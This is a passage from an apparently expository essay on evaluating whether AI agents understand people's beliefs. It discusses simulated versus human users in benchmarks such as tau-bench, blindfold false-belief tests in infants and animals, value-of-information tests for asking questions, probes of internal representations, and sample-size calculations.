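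Verdicts can differ even when all the judges are experts. In *Roleplay-doh* (2024), counsellors wrote principles to make AI-played patients more realistic, then compared patients with and without them. Five outside counsellors saw less improvement from the principles than the counsellors who had written them. The outside counsellors also often disagreed with one another, partly because they had different ideas of what makes a patient authentic. The counsellors who wrote the principles may have been inclined to see an improvement in their own work, so the outsiders' smaller estimate isn't necessarily wrong.

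Live participants can also misjudge how helpful a model is. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) had people solve crosswords with help from several early language models. They clearly preferred one called TextDavinci and thought it more helpful than the others. But it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of the five puzzles, and on another they did worse with its help. One hypothesis in the study is that the model gave wrong answers so fluently that people took them for help.

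Which of these people to believe depends on what the tester wants to know. Only Maria can report whether she felt her assistant understood her. She is a less reliable judge of whether it improved her budget, because she may not notice an error it introduced. A tester who wanted to know what she believed before the assistant wrote to her would have had to ask her then. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this with Diplomacy players by having them enter their planned moves before talking. These studies mostly concern satisfaction, enjoyment and realism, so they are only indirect evidence of how well outsiders can judge understanding.

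### Working out a team's beliefs from its conversation

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) tested directly whether readers of a conversation can tell what its participants believed. It used recordings of a search task from 2010. One person walked through a building looking for coloured boxes, while another, who had an incomplete map of it, gave spoken directions. Six conversations, with 1,142 utterances in total, also had video from a camera on the searcher's head.

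Three language models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open model Gemma) read the transcripts and, after each utterance, recorded what each team member believed, wanted and had committed to. Two students did the same without the video, then again with it. The researchers used the students' second set of records as the correct answers and counted how often the students' first set and each model's records differed from it.

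On this count, o3-mini and Gemma did slightly better than the students without video, averaging about 1.1 discrepancies per utterance compared with 1.4. Claude did worse, averaging 3.0. The students recorded beliefs that nothing in the reference records supported less often than the models did. They did this 233 times across the six conversations, compared with 446 for Gemma, 645 for o3-mini and 1,510 for Claude.

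But language models did the counting. Each model judged its own records, and Claude judged the students'. When the researchers checked the discrepancies in one conversation by hand, many turned out to be wrong.

| Whose records | Judge | Discrepancies checked | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 |
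| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 |

The students made the fewest confirmed errors in this conversation, although before the check they appeared to have made slightly more errors than two of the models. This ranking is still uncertain because the check doesn't show how many real errors each judge missed. The choice of judge may have affected the results as much as the quality of the records did.

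Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's definition of a mistake may also count correct records as wrong. One of their four categories is a "belief contradiction", in which the records give the two team members opposing beliefs about the same fact. But a director with an incomplete map may believe that a green box is in one room while the searcher can see it in another, and false-belief tests are meant to check whether such differences are tracked.

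The reference records are also only the students' interpretation. The video shows which room the searcher was in, but not which room the searcher thought it was, and nobody asked the team members.

A tester can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what each person will know. Huang et al. (2023) did this with 57 people who played a rescue mission in the video game *Minecraft*. Some victims were worth more points but would die after five minutes, and a device beeped to show which kind were in a room. The researchers taught one group of players about both the points and the beeps, a second group only about the points, and a third group about neither.

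Three graduate students who knew the game well watched videos of the missions and guessed which training each player had received. They were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They also predicted which kind of victim the player would rescue next, with 67.3% accuracy. Three AI programs, which weren't language models, were right 64% to 80% of the time about the player's training and 70% to 96% of the time about the next rescue. The comparison favoured the programs, which could use detailed logs and survey answers, while the observers had only the video and couldn't replay it.

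The observers' errors show why someone who knows what to look for can still misread what they see. One player rescued only the high-value victims in the first five minutes, so an observer assumed that the player had learned about the points. The player had received neither kind of training, and may have hurried to the victims who would die first. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so the observer couldn't tell them apart by watching, but a partner could have asked the player.

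### Simulated customers

A simulated user seems to solve many of these problems, since its instructions state its goals. Whether it can replace a person depends on whether agents do equally well with both.

τ-bench is a widely used test in which an agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer might ask to return a lamp or change a flight, and the agent looks up records and makes the changes that company policy allows. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the expected state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who acted out the same 165 tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. They compared the results with those from 31 language models playing the customer.

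To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, they calculated the *User-Sim Index*:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcome + ratings) / 6

Each part runs from 0 to 100. The first four compare how the customers behave, including how they write, how much detail they give, how often they express uncertainty and how they react when things go wrong. For each behaviour, if the simulator's rate is M and the human rate is H:

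similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares how customers rate the agent afterwards.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while three separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. Of the 16.7-point gap, about 7 points come from writing style and less than 1 from the agent's success rate. A simulator can therefore sound quite unlike a customer and still give a fair estimate of how often the agent succeeds, at least on average across levels of difficulty. This makes the separate parts of the index worth checking when choosing a simulator.

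More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a customer, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models specially trained to simulate users or sound human did worse than most of the general-purpose models.

The most important difference for a test of understanding is that simulated customers reveal more than real ones. A real customer might open by saying she needs help with a return, while a simulator often gives a full name, email address, order number and date in its first message. Simulators are also more polite and less likely to complain. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

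The scripted target in MindGames had the opposite fault, because it never volunteered information. An agent that can't find out what its partner knows will look worse with that bot than with people, and better with a simulated customer who explains everything in the first message.

This bias can change which agent scores higher. Suppose that agent A always asks for missing details and completes 80% of tasks with any customer. Agent B never asks, and completes 85% when the customer provides everything at once but 40% otherwise. If simulated customers provide everything 95% of the time, B will score about 83% and beat A. If people do so only half the time, B will score 62.5% with them and fall behind A. These numbers are invented, but the bias could affect agents unequally in this way, favouring those that don't ask.

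Simulators also rate agents differently than people do. Given the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 55% of the rating scale higher than the participants did. Its overall ratings were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task.

The participants' judgments of success hardly matched the database check. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and in about 67% of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the check, which can reject a valid solution and can't distinguish a partial success from a complete failure. Other researchers have also found errors in some of the tasks. But as with the crosswords, the participants may sometimes have been wrong. They couldn't see the database, so some may have believed an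 agent that wrongly told them their refund was complete.

### Whom simulated users represent worst

A simulated user that resembles the average customer may still be a poor substitute for many real customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria with a simulated user on 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. GPT-4o was the agent in every conversation and also played the simulated user. The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

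The tasks came from six levels of difficulty, with three tasks at each. The researchers measured the simulator's error as:

error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The vertical bars prevent an overestimate at one level from canceling an underestimate at another. The table gives this error in percentage points. Its last column, calculated from the reported figures, subtracts the agent's success rate with people from its average with the simulated user, which was 50%.

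| Group | Agent's success with people | Error | Simulated minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 | −2.1 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 | 9.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 | 16.6 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 | 3.8 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 | 6.5 |
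| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 | 6.3 |

The simulated user was worst at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an error of 20.3 points across all ages, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with them. The difference in success between the two dialect groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences in success between the countries weren't significant.

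A company that tested its agent only with this simulator would expect about half of these tasks to succeed, which would be roughly right for white American customers but much too optimistic for older Black customers. The result also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o completed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

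### Do simulated users make agents look better or worse?

The two studies seem to disagree about the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users generally make agents look better than they are. Seshadri and colleagues found the same on moderately difficult tasks, but on the hardest tasks simulated users made agents look worse. GPT-4o completed none of the hardest tasks with the simulated user, but 30.8% of them with people in the United States.

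Part of this disagreement comes from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. They ran every task five times with the simulated user, and the hardest level consists of tasks that failed all five times. People can only match or beat a simulated score of zero, and at the easiest level, where all five runs succeeded, they can only match the simulator or do worse. Some tasks also land in these two levels by chance. A task that the agent would complete 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵). Running the chosen tasks again with the simulated user would show how much of the gap is due to luck.

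Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since 30.8% is far from zero. A simulated user might misread the same instruction in every run, while at least some people read it correctly. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference, both here and at the level where the simulated success rate was 60% and people managed 39.0%.

Averaged across all levels, the two studies mostly agree. The agent in *Lost in Simulation* succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans and 50% with simulated users, so simulation made it look somewhat better. This gap is smaller than the largest in Zhou and colleagues' study, but the agents, tasks, simulators and participants all differed.

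Both studies may also exaggerate how difficult real customers are. Their participants were acting out written instructions rather than returning something they had bought, and if they overlook a line, the conversation will fail the database check however good the agent is. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. Real customers can be vague or impatient, but they are less likely to forget what they want to return. Some of the apparent "easy mode" may therefore come from a language model following written instructions more carefully than people do.

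Better prompts help only partly. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed. This brought some behaviours closer to people's but lowered the model's index from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they used. Seshadri and colleagues told simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups.

### What spectator tests and transcripts do well

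None of this makes live people the best choice for every test. One reason is cost. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two agents' success rates, at the usual level of significance. A standard approximation for the number of conversations each agent needs is:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Detecting a difference of five percentage points in success rate takes about 1,480 conversations per agent if the rates are around 64%, as in Zhou and colleagues' study with people. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, testing each agent would take roughly 230 hours of people's time. A model can answer 1,480 story questions in an afternoon.

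Story tests can also be repeated with a single detail changed. Ullman could make the popcorn bag transparent and leave nearly every other word of the story alone, so any change in the model's answer had to come from that edit or from chance. A tester can't rerun a conversation with Maria this way. Once she learns that the budget moved, she no longer has the false belief the test depended on, and a different person would bring different habits and expectations.

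A question about one belief can also isolate a single inference, because the agent's answer doesn't depend on how well it does algebra or explains a method. Slater and colleagues needed both kinds of test to find that Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually answer questions about a false belief but often couldn't create one.

Another advantage of transcripts is that researchers can return to them with new questions. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested current models on conversations recorded more than a decade before those models existed. They could replace their judges and recount the errors without recruiting anyone.

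Some tests would also be wrong to run on people. Several of Gong and colleagues' participants discussed depression with models, including a model whose ethical ratings had fallen after training. A story or a simulated patient is a safer way to test whether a model will give dangerous advice to someone in crisis. The persuasion experiments raise a milder form of this problem, because an agent that succeeds changes a real person's political views.

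Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Story tests could be run before the simulations, but using them as a strict filter is risky. GPT-5 staged most of the false-belief stories it had answered questions about incorrectly, so a tester who required perfect answers would have missed those successes.

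## Which results would separate understanding from prediction

Suppose five AI office assistants each complete 90% of their tasks with Maria and her colleagues. The score can't show which of them understands Maria, because each could have earned it in a different way. To find out, a tester has to change something about Maria and see whether each assistant's behaviour changes to match.

### Five agents with the same score

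The *forecaster* predicts people accurately but doesn't act on its predictions. Llama-2 behaved much like this against the partner that always played Rock. A forecaster can still score well if its usual behaviour happens to suit the task.

The *reward-tracker* repeats whatever has earned reward before, like the tabular learner in the same games.

The *charmer* has a manner that persuades nearly everybody, so it doesn't need to know anything about the person it is talking to.

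The *rule-follower* has associative theory of mind. It uses rules such as "people open the folder where they last saved a file", and it may have thousands of them.

The *causal agent* works out what Maria believes and wants, and from that how she would respond to each thing it could do.

The table shows what each agent should do under five changes to the test.

| Change | Forecaster | Reward-tracker | Charmer | Rule-follower | Causal agent |
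|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's knowledge changes but her visible behaviour doesn't | May change its forecast, but not its action | Carries on until the rewards change | Carries on | Carries on, unless it has a rule for the situation | Changes its action at once |
| The tester shows the partner's mental state instead of hiding it | Forecasts better, acts the same | Acts the same | Acts the same | Does better if its rules use such descriptions | Uses it at once; when it is hidden, tries to find it out |
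| A recording replaces the live partner | Forecasts worse, acts the same | Drifts, because rewards no longer depend on its moves | Carries on | Carries on, or applies a rule for inattentive people | Checks whether the partner is responding, then stops trying to influence her |
| The partner is of a new kind | Acts the same | Starts badly and relearns by trial and error | Succeeds only if its manner still works | Fails where its rules don't apply | Adapts as soon as it learns how this partner differs |
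| The agent can ask a question | May ask, but doesn't use the answer | Asks if asking has paid before | Asks as part of its manner | Asks when a request looks ambiguous | Asks only when the answer could change its action |

A real model is probably a mixture of these pure cases. In MindGames, o3 did very well with the scripted target when o3 could see the target's mental state and very badly when it couldn't. That looks most like the rule-follower, but a causal agent that tends to talk too soon would get the same result.

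An agent that understands its partner can still fail any of these tests for unrelated reasons, such as losing track of a long conversation. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success, unless the agent passes an equally hard version of the task that doesn't require understanding the partner.

Some of the agents are easy to tell apart. A new kind of partner exposes the reward-tracker within a few episodes, as long as the tester scores those episodes separately from later ones, when the agent has had time to relearn. A partner who is immune to charm exposes the charmer. The rule-follower is much harder to distinguish from the causal agent, because a long enough list of rules could produce the right behaviour in every row. This is the behaviour-rule objection, which psychologists designed the blindfold test to address.

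### The blindfold test

One test uses a cue whose meaning the subject can know only from its own experience. Heyes (2014), in *False belief in infancy*, credits the idea to a 1975 dissertation by Novey. She had proposed it herself in 1998 as a test for animals. Povinelli and Vonk apply the same logic with buckets, only one of which an animal can see through.

In the version that Heyes recommends for infants, each infant wears each of two visors during a game. One is red and see-through, the other blue and opaque, but they look the same from the outside except for their colour. The infant doesn't see anyone else wear either visor until the test, when an adult puts one on while somebody moves a toy. An infant who expects the adult to know about the move only when the adult's visor is red can't have learned this by watching how people in red and blue visors behave.

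Meltzoff and Brooks tried the method with 18-month-olds in 2008. Some infants had experience with an opaque blindfold and others with a trick one that looked opaque but was see-through when close to the eyes. Those who knew the trick blindfold were more likely to follow the gaze of an adult wearing one.

Senju and colleagues (2011) extended the test to false beliefs. They gave each of 36 infants of the same age experience with one of the two kinds of blindfold, then showed them all the same video. In the video, a puppet puts a toy in the left of two boxes, and a woman who is watching puts on a blindfold. The puppet takes the toy away, and then she removes the blindfold. Two windows light up to signal that she is about to reach for a box. An eye tracker recorded where each infant looked.

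Of the 18 infants who had experience with the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first at the left-hand window, as if they expected the woman to search where she had last seen the toy. Only 6 of the 18 who had experience with the trick blindfold did so. If the woman could see through her blindfold, she would have seen the toy leave and had no reason to prefer either box.

Heyes calls the study very promising but offers other explanations for the result. Infants who had experienced the trick blindfold may have found it less distracting in the video, which would have made them more likely to notice the toy leaving. They would then have had no reason to look left, whatever they thought the woman had seen. The infants also didn't wear the blindfolds throughout. The experimenters held them in front of the infants, who could have recognised ordinary thin and thick cloth and applied what they already knew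 about how people behave around it. The experimenter may also have acted differently with the two kinds of blindfold. In *How fresh a look?*, Scott and Baillargeon reject Heyes's wider argument that simple reactions to novelty could explain all the published evidence of false-belief understanding in infants.

The looking method itself is also in some doubt. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from many laboratories on a simpler distinction, between someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't. The 703 adults looked differently in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers didn't show the difference the researchers had predicted. The study didn't use blindfolds, so it doesn't directly contradict Senju's result, but it makes that result, which came from 36 infants, look less secure.

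### Apes and dogs

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, ran a similar test with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, using a screen instead of a blindfold. Half of the apes learned that they could see through the screen from close up, and half learned that they couldn't, but both versions looked opaque from a distance. The apes then watched a video in which a man sees an object go into one of two boxes and hides behind the screen. A character in an ape costume moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds.

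The researchers measured where the apes looked during those six seconds:

looking score = (time on original box − time on other box) / (time on original box + time on other box)

A score of 1 means the ape looked only at the box where the man last saw the object, and 0 means it looked at both equally. Apes who knew the screen as opaque scored significantly above zero and significantly higher than those who knew it as see-through.

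The researchers designed the study with Heyes's objections in mind. They used cloth that the apes didn't normally see, and the same experimenter made the same movements with both screens. The eye tracker also showed that the two groups paid equal attention to the screen and to the object as it moved.

The evidence is still rather limited. Seventeen of the 47 apes never looked at either box during the reach, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.033), and their first looks did not differ.

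Chimpanzees had given mixed results in earlier tests of this kind. They didn't prefer to beg from a person whose visor they knew was see-through. But when they competed with a person for food, they tried to steal it from behind the lid they knew blocked the person's view. Kano and colleagues suggest that competition motivates chimpanzees more. An AI agent might similarly use what it knows about a partner in one kind of task and ignore it in another.

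The dogs' results in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) look more like the forecaster's. The researchers tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels of different colours, one containing a clear screen and the other an opaque one. At the start of the first experiment, an experimenter chopped food out of sight, and 23 of the 32 dogs went first to the tunnel that would let them see her, so the dogs generally remembered which tunnel was which. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through the clear screen than when she looked at the opaque one. In a second experiment, the dogs didn't prefer to steal the treat that she couldn't see.

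Without the check at the start, we couldn't tell whether the dogs failed because they had forgotten about the screens or because they remembered but didn't apply that knowledge to someone else. A test of an AI agent should include the same check.

### Can a rule still pass?

Philosophers point out that the blindfold test doesn't exclude every rule. An ape could learn that the screen blocks the line between a pair of eyes and an object, then apply the rule that agents search the last place to which they had a clear line, without thinking of the man as seeing anything. Kano and colleagues reply that whether a screen is see-through is a fact about what somebody can see from a certain place, so the ape has at least learned something psychological from its own experience and applied it to another individual.

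Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, devised a stricter version with two telescopes. Both had clear lenses that let the viewer see the room, but one was part of an optical device that made a set of red dots on the wall disappear. Nobody has everyday experience of people looking through a transparent object that hides only red dots, so an ordinary rule about barriers doesn't help.

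Conway and colleagues used telescopes to test whether adults automatically work out what others see. In the usual task, people say whether a number matches the dots they can see in a picture of a room, and they answer more slowly when a figure in the room would see a different number. If people are slower because they represent the figure's view, a telescope that hides the dots from the figure should change the effect. The researchers found no evidence that it did. An earlier experiment had produced the same slowing with an arrow in place of the figure, so the figure may simply direct attention to one side of the room.

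These participants were told to ignore the figure, so the result doesn't show that adults are unable to reason about what someone sees through a trick telescope. The arrow is still a useful control for testing AI agents. If an agent gives the same "considerate" response when the tester replaces Maria with a printer, the response doesn't depend on her having a mind.

Even an agent that passes might track something simpler than beliefs. The psychologists Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed that infants and adults share a quick system that records where each person last encountered an object. Such a system would be enough for the boxes, but it wouldn't cover mistakes about what an object is. Suppose Maria has seen "Draft 7" in the archive but doesn't realise that it is the budget. She will look for the budget elsewhere. An agent that only records who has seen what would wrongly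 conclude that she needs no help.

### A blindfold test for an office assistant

Researchers don't appear to have published a full blindfold test of a language-model agent, although Rocca's word game changes what a partner knows while keeping the task the same. A blindfold test would be easy to build in software. The tester invents two message channels with meaningless names, "Orlo" and "Venn". The agent first receives messages through both. In half of the runs, only Orlo's notices show files that a colleague has moved, and in the other half only Venn's do. The agent never sees anyone else use either channel.

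Then Maria joins the task. The log shows that she was reading the Orlo channel when a colleague moved the budget, and she writes that she is about to finish it. Her words and actions are identical in every run. An agent that understands how Orlo affected what she knows should tell her about the move only in the runs where Orlo leaves such notices out.

The tester should also ask the agent, in separate runs, which channel shows the notices. If the agent answers correctly but warns Maria equally often in both conditions, it is in the same position as Lonardo's dogs. If it correctly says what Maria believes but doesn't warn her, it has shown prediction rather than understanding.

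The channel names are new, but the agent has surely read that people who miss a message don't know what was in it. A rule about missed messages would therefore be enough to pass the test, just as a rule about lines of sight would be. Testers can make this explanation less plausible by giving Maria several reasons for not knowing something and the agent several ways to help, then testing combinations the agent hasn't met. This is the intervening-variable approach from the animal debate, and it is more practical with an AI agent than with a raven because testers can run thousands of combinations.

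A tester can also reset an AI agent and run exactly the same episode under both conditions. Senju needed two groups of infants because an infant who has learned that a blindfold is opaque can't unlearn it.

### Replacing the partner with a recording

*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes the *still-face* procedure, which developmental psychologists use to test whether babies expect other people to respond to them. A mother plays with her baby, then looks at the baby with a neutral expression without moving or speaking, then resumes play. From about two months, babies look at her less and show less pleasure when she goes still. But a motionless face is strange in itself, so babies may find it upsetting even if they don't expect a response.

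Murray and Trevarthen (1985) had mothers and babies of about two months interact over closed-circuit television, so that each saw the other live on a screen. They then played the babies a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. She was as lively as before, but her smiles and words no longer responded to what the baby did. The babies became less attentive and more distressed.

The recording came after the live session, so the babies may have been tired or bored. Rochat, Neisser and Marian (1998) did not find the effect in babies of the same age. Nadel and colleagues (1999) then switched from live to recorded and back to live without a visible break, and reported that the babies looked at their mothers less during the recording and recovered afterwards, which tiredness wouldn't explain. The effect therefore seems real in some conditions but hard to reproduce.

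Sensitivity to a recording is limited evidence of understanding. A baby could notice that a toy had stopped responding to its kicks, and nobody would say that the baby had understood the toy. The sensitivity shows that the subject keeps track of whether its own actions have effects. The subject needs to do this to influence someone, but it can do it without any idea of what that person thinks.

To use this control with an AI agent, a tester saves the partner's messages from one conversation and plays them to a fresh run of the agent. The agent will probably write something different, so the replies won't quite fit. The tester has to make the misfit subtle, since any language model can notice that "Yes, Tuesday" doesn't answer a question about lamps. One way is to let the partner reply only by choosing among a few standard actions, such as opening a folder. Each recorded action then makes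 sense by itself, even though it isn't a response to the agent's new messages. The tester should follow Nadel in switching the conversation from live to recorded and back.

The causal agent should find out what is wrong, perhaps by asking Maria to open a particular folder and seeing whether she does, while an agent that relies on charm will keep encouraging the recording.

Testers can also use recordings to check their measures. For example, judges might read the transcripts and rate how well the agent understood its partner. If their ratings are the same for live and recorded partners, they are rating the agent's manner, because its messages could not have affected a recorded partner.

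### When a question is worth asking

Asking questions is part of finding out what someone knows or wants, but an agent that asks about everything is no better at understanding people than one that never asks. Decision theorists measure what a question is worth by its *value of information*:

value of information = expected result if one learns the answer first − expected result of the best choice without it

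Suppose Maria tells her assistant to send the budget to a committee. The budget has a short version and a full version, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants the short one. If it sends the wrong version, she will need 30 minutes to fix the mistake, while interrupting her with a question will take 5 minutes.

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is the short version, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes. Knowing the answer would eliminate that loss. Asking takes 5 minutes, so the assistant should ask, which saves Maria 4 minutes on average.

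If the agent were 95% sure, the answer would save only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes on average, so it should go ahead without asking. The break-even point is a 1 in 6 chance of being wrong, because 30 × 1/6 = 5.

Now suppose the assistant is again only 70% sure what Maria wants, but the committee accepts only full versions. The assistant will send the full version whatever she says, so asking her wastes 5 minutes.

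A tester can pair the first case with the last one, keep Maria's request word for word the same, and compare how often the agent asks in each. The causal agent should nearly always ask in the first and hardly ever in the last. An agent that asks 80% of the time in both probably has a habit of asking when a request looks ambiguous, and it would have scored high on a test with only the first case.

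The tester also has to check that the agent uses what it learns. Maria should answer "short" in half of the runs and "full" in the other half, and the agent should send the matching version. In MindGames, prompting made some of the weaker models ask more questions, but those models didn't win more often.

This test isn't enough by itself, because an agent could use the same calculation to decide whether to check that the printer has paper. It measures whether the agent treats Maria's wishes as unknown and relevant to its decision. The tester therefore shouldn't mention that her preference might matter, since noticing this is much of what the agent has to do in a real office. But the tester does have to make the costs clear. Otherwise, an agent that asks in the last case may only be double-checking the committee's rule.

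### Evidence from inside the model

All these tests infer what is inside an agent from its behaviour. Block argued that behaviour can't settle this, but researchers studying language models can also read and change the models' internal activations.

Sobotka and colleagues trained probes that could recover an opponent's strategy from a model's internal representations, even though the model's play didn't reflect it. Finding information in a representation therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes too.

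*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used probes to read from a model's activations what a character in a story believed. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found considerably changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traced in more detail how Llama-3-70B tracks beliefs. The model marks characters, objects and states by their order in the story and uses these markers to retrieve what a character believes. When the story says that one character can see another, the model takes an extra step to retrieve what the second character did.

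These are good reasons to think that some models' answers about beliefs depend on internal records of those beliefs. But both studies used stories, so they show only what causes the model's answers to a tester. In the forecaster, the same kind of record would affect its answers but not what it did with Maria.

A direct test would change the model's representation of a person's beliefs during an interaction. Suppose the model represents Maria as thinking the budget is still in the team folder, and it warns her that the file has moved. Researchers could alter that representation so that it encodes that she knows about the move. If the model then stops warning her, the original representation was helping to cause the warnings. To rule out general damage to the model, the researchers would need to show that a change of the same size in a random direction doesn't have this effect. They would also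 need to check that the model can still identify the file's actual location, because the edit might have altered that information too.

This would also give Povinelli and Vonk's opponents a more direct test than they had with chimpanzees, where researchers could only infer a single intervening state from behaviour. With a language model, researchers could check if one internal change has the right effect whether Maria was out of the office, reading the wrong channel or misled by a colleague. If each case needs a different change, the model more likely has a collection of rules. Even a single state might represent "Maria wasn't there" rather than what she believes, so the cases have to include some in which she was present and still didn't find out.

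### How many episodes the tests need

Several of these tests look for a modest difference between two rates, such as how often an agent warns Maria when she does and doesn't know about the move. The approximation for comparing two agents' success rates, n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d², works equally well for two conditions with the same agent. With rates near one half, a difference of 10 percentage points and the more exact 15.68 in place of 16, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% threshold takes this many independent episodes per condition:

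n = 15.68 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 392

The two conditions together therefore need 784 episodes.

Often the tester wants to compare two such differences. For example, an agent may give more warnings when the log mentions Venn, simply because it associates that channel with trouble. To check, the tester can repeat the experiment with an automatic backup program in Maria's place and see whether the channel makes a bigger difference when the partner is a person. Each of the two differences has its own random error, so the variance doubles. Detecting a 10-point gap between them takes:

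n = 2 × 392 = 784

Four cells of 784 episodes each make 3,136 episodes in total. Running them with human partners would take about 470 hours at nine minutes per task.

The episodes also have to be independent, and reruns of the same scenario aren't. If a tester runs each scenario 20 times in one condition and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of episodes rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 392 to about 1,140 per condition. Using the same scenarios in both conditions offsets much of this increase, because differences in difficulty between scenarios then largely cancel out.

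Most of the experiments so far have been much smaller. With 30 games per condition, as in Rocca's word game, a tester can reliably detect only differences of about 36 points or more. This is enough to distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from most of the other models, but not to rank the others.

MindGames shows how much the number of games matters when comparing differences. With the scripted target, seeing the target's mental state raised o3's success rate by 59 percentage points and lowered people's by 7. That 66-point gap is far above the roughly 20 points that about 200 games per cell can detect. With human targets who had assigned values, the gap was 14 points, but 35 to 62 games per cell can reliably detect only gaps of about 42 points or more.
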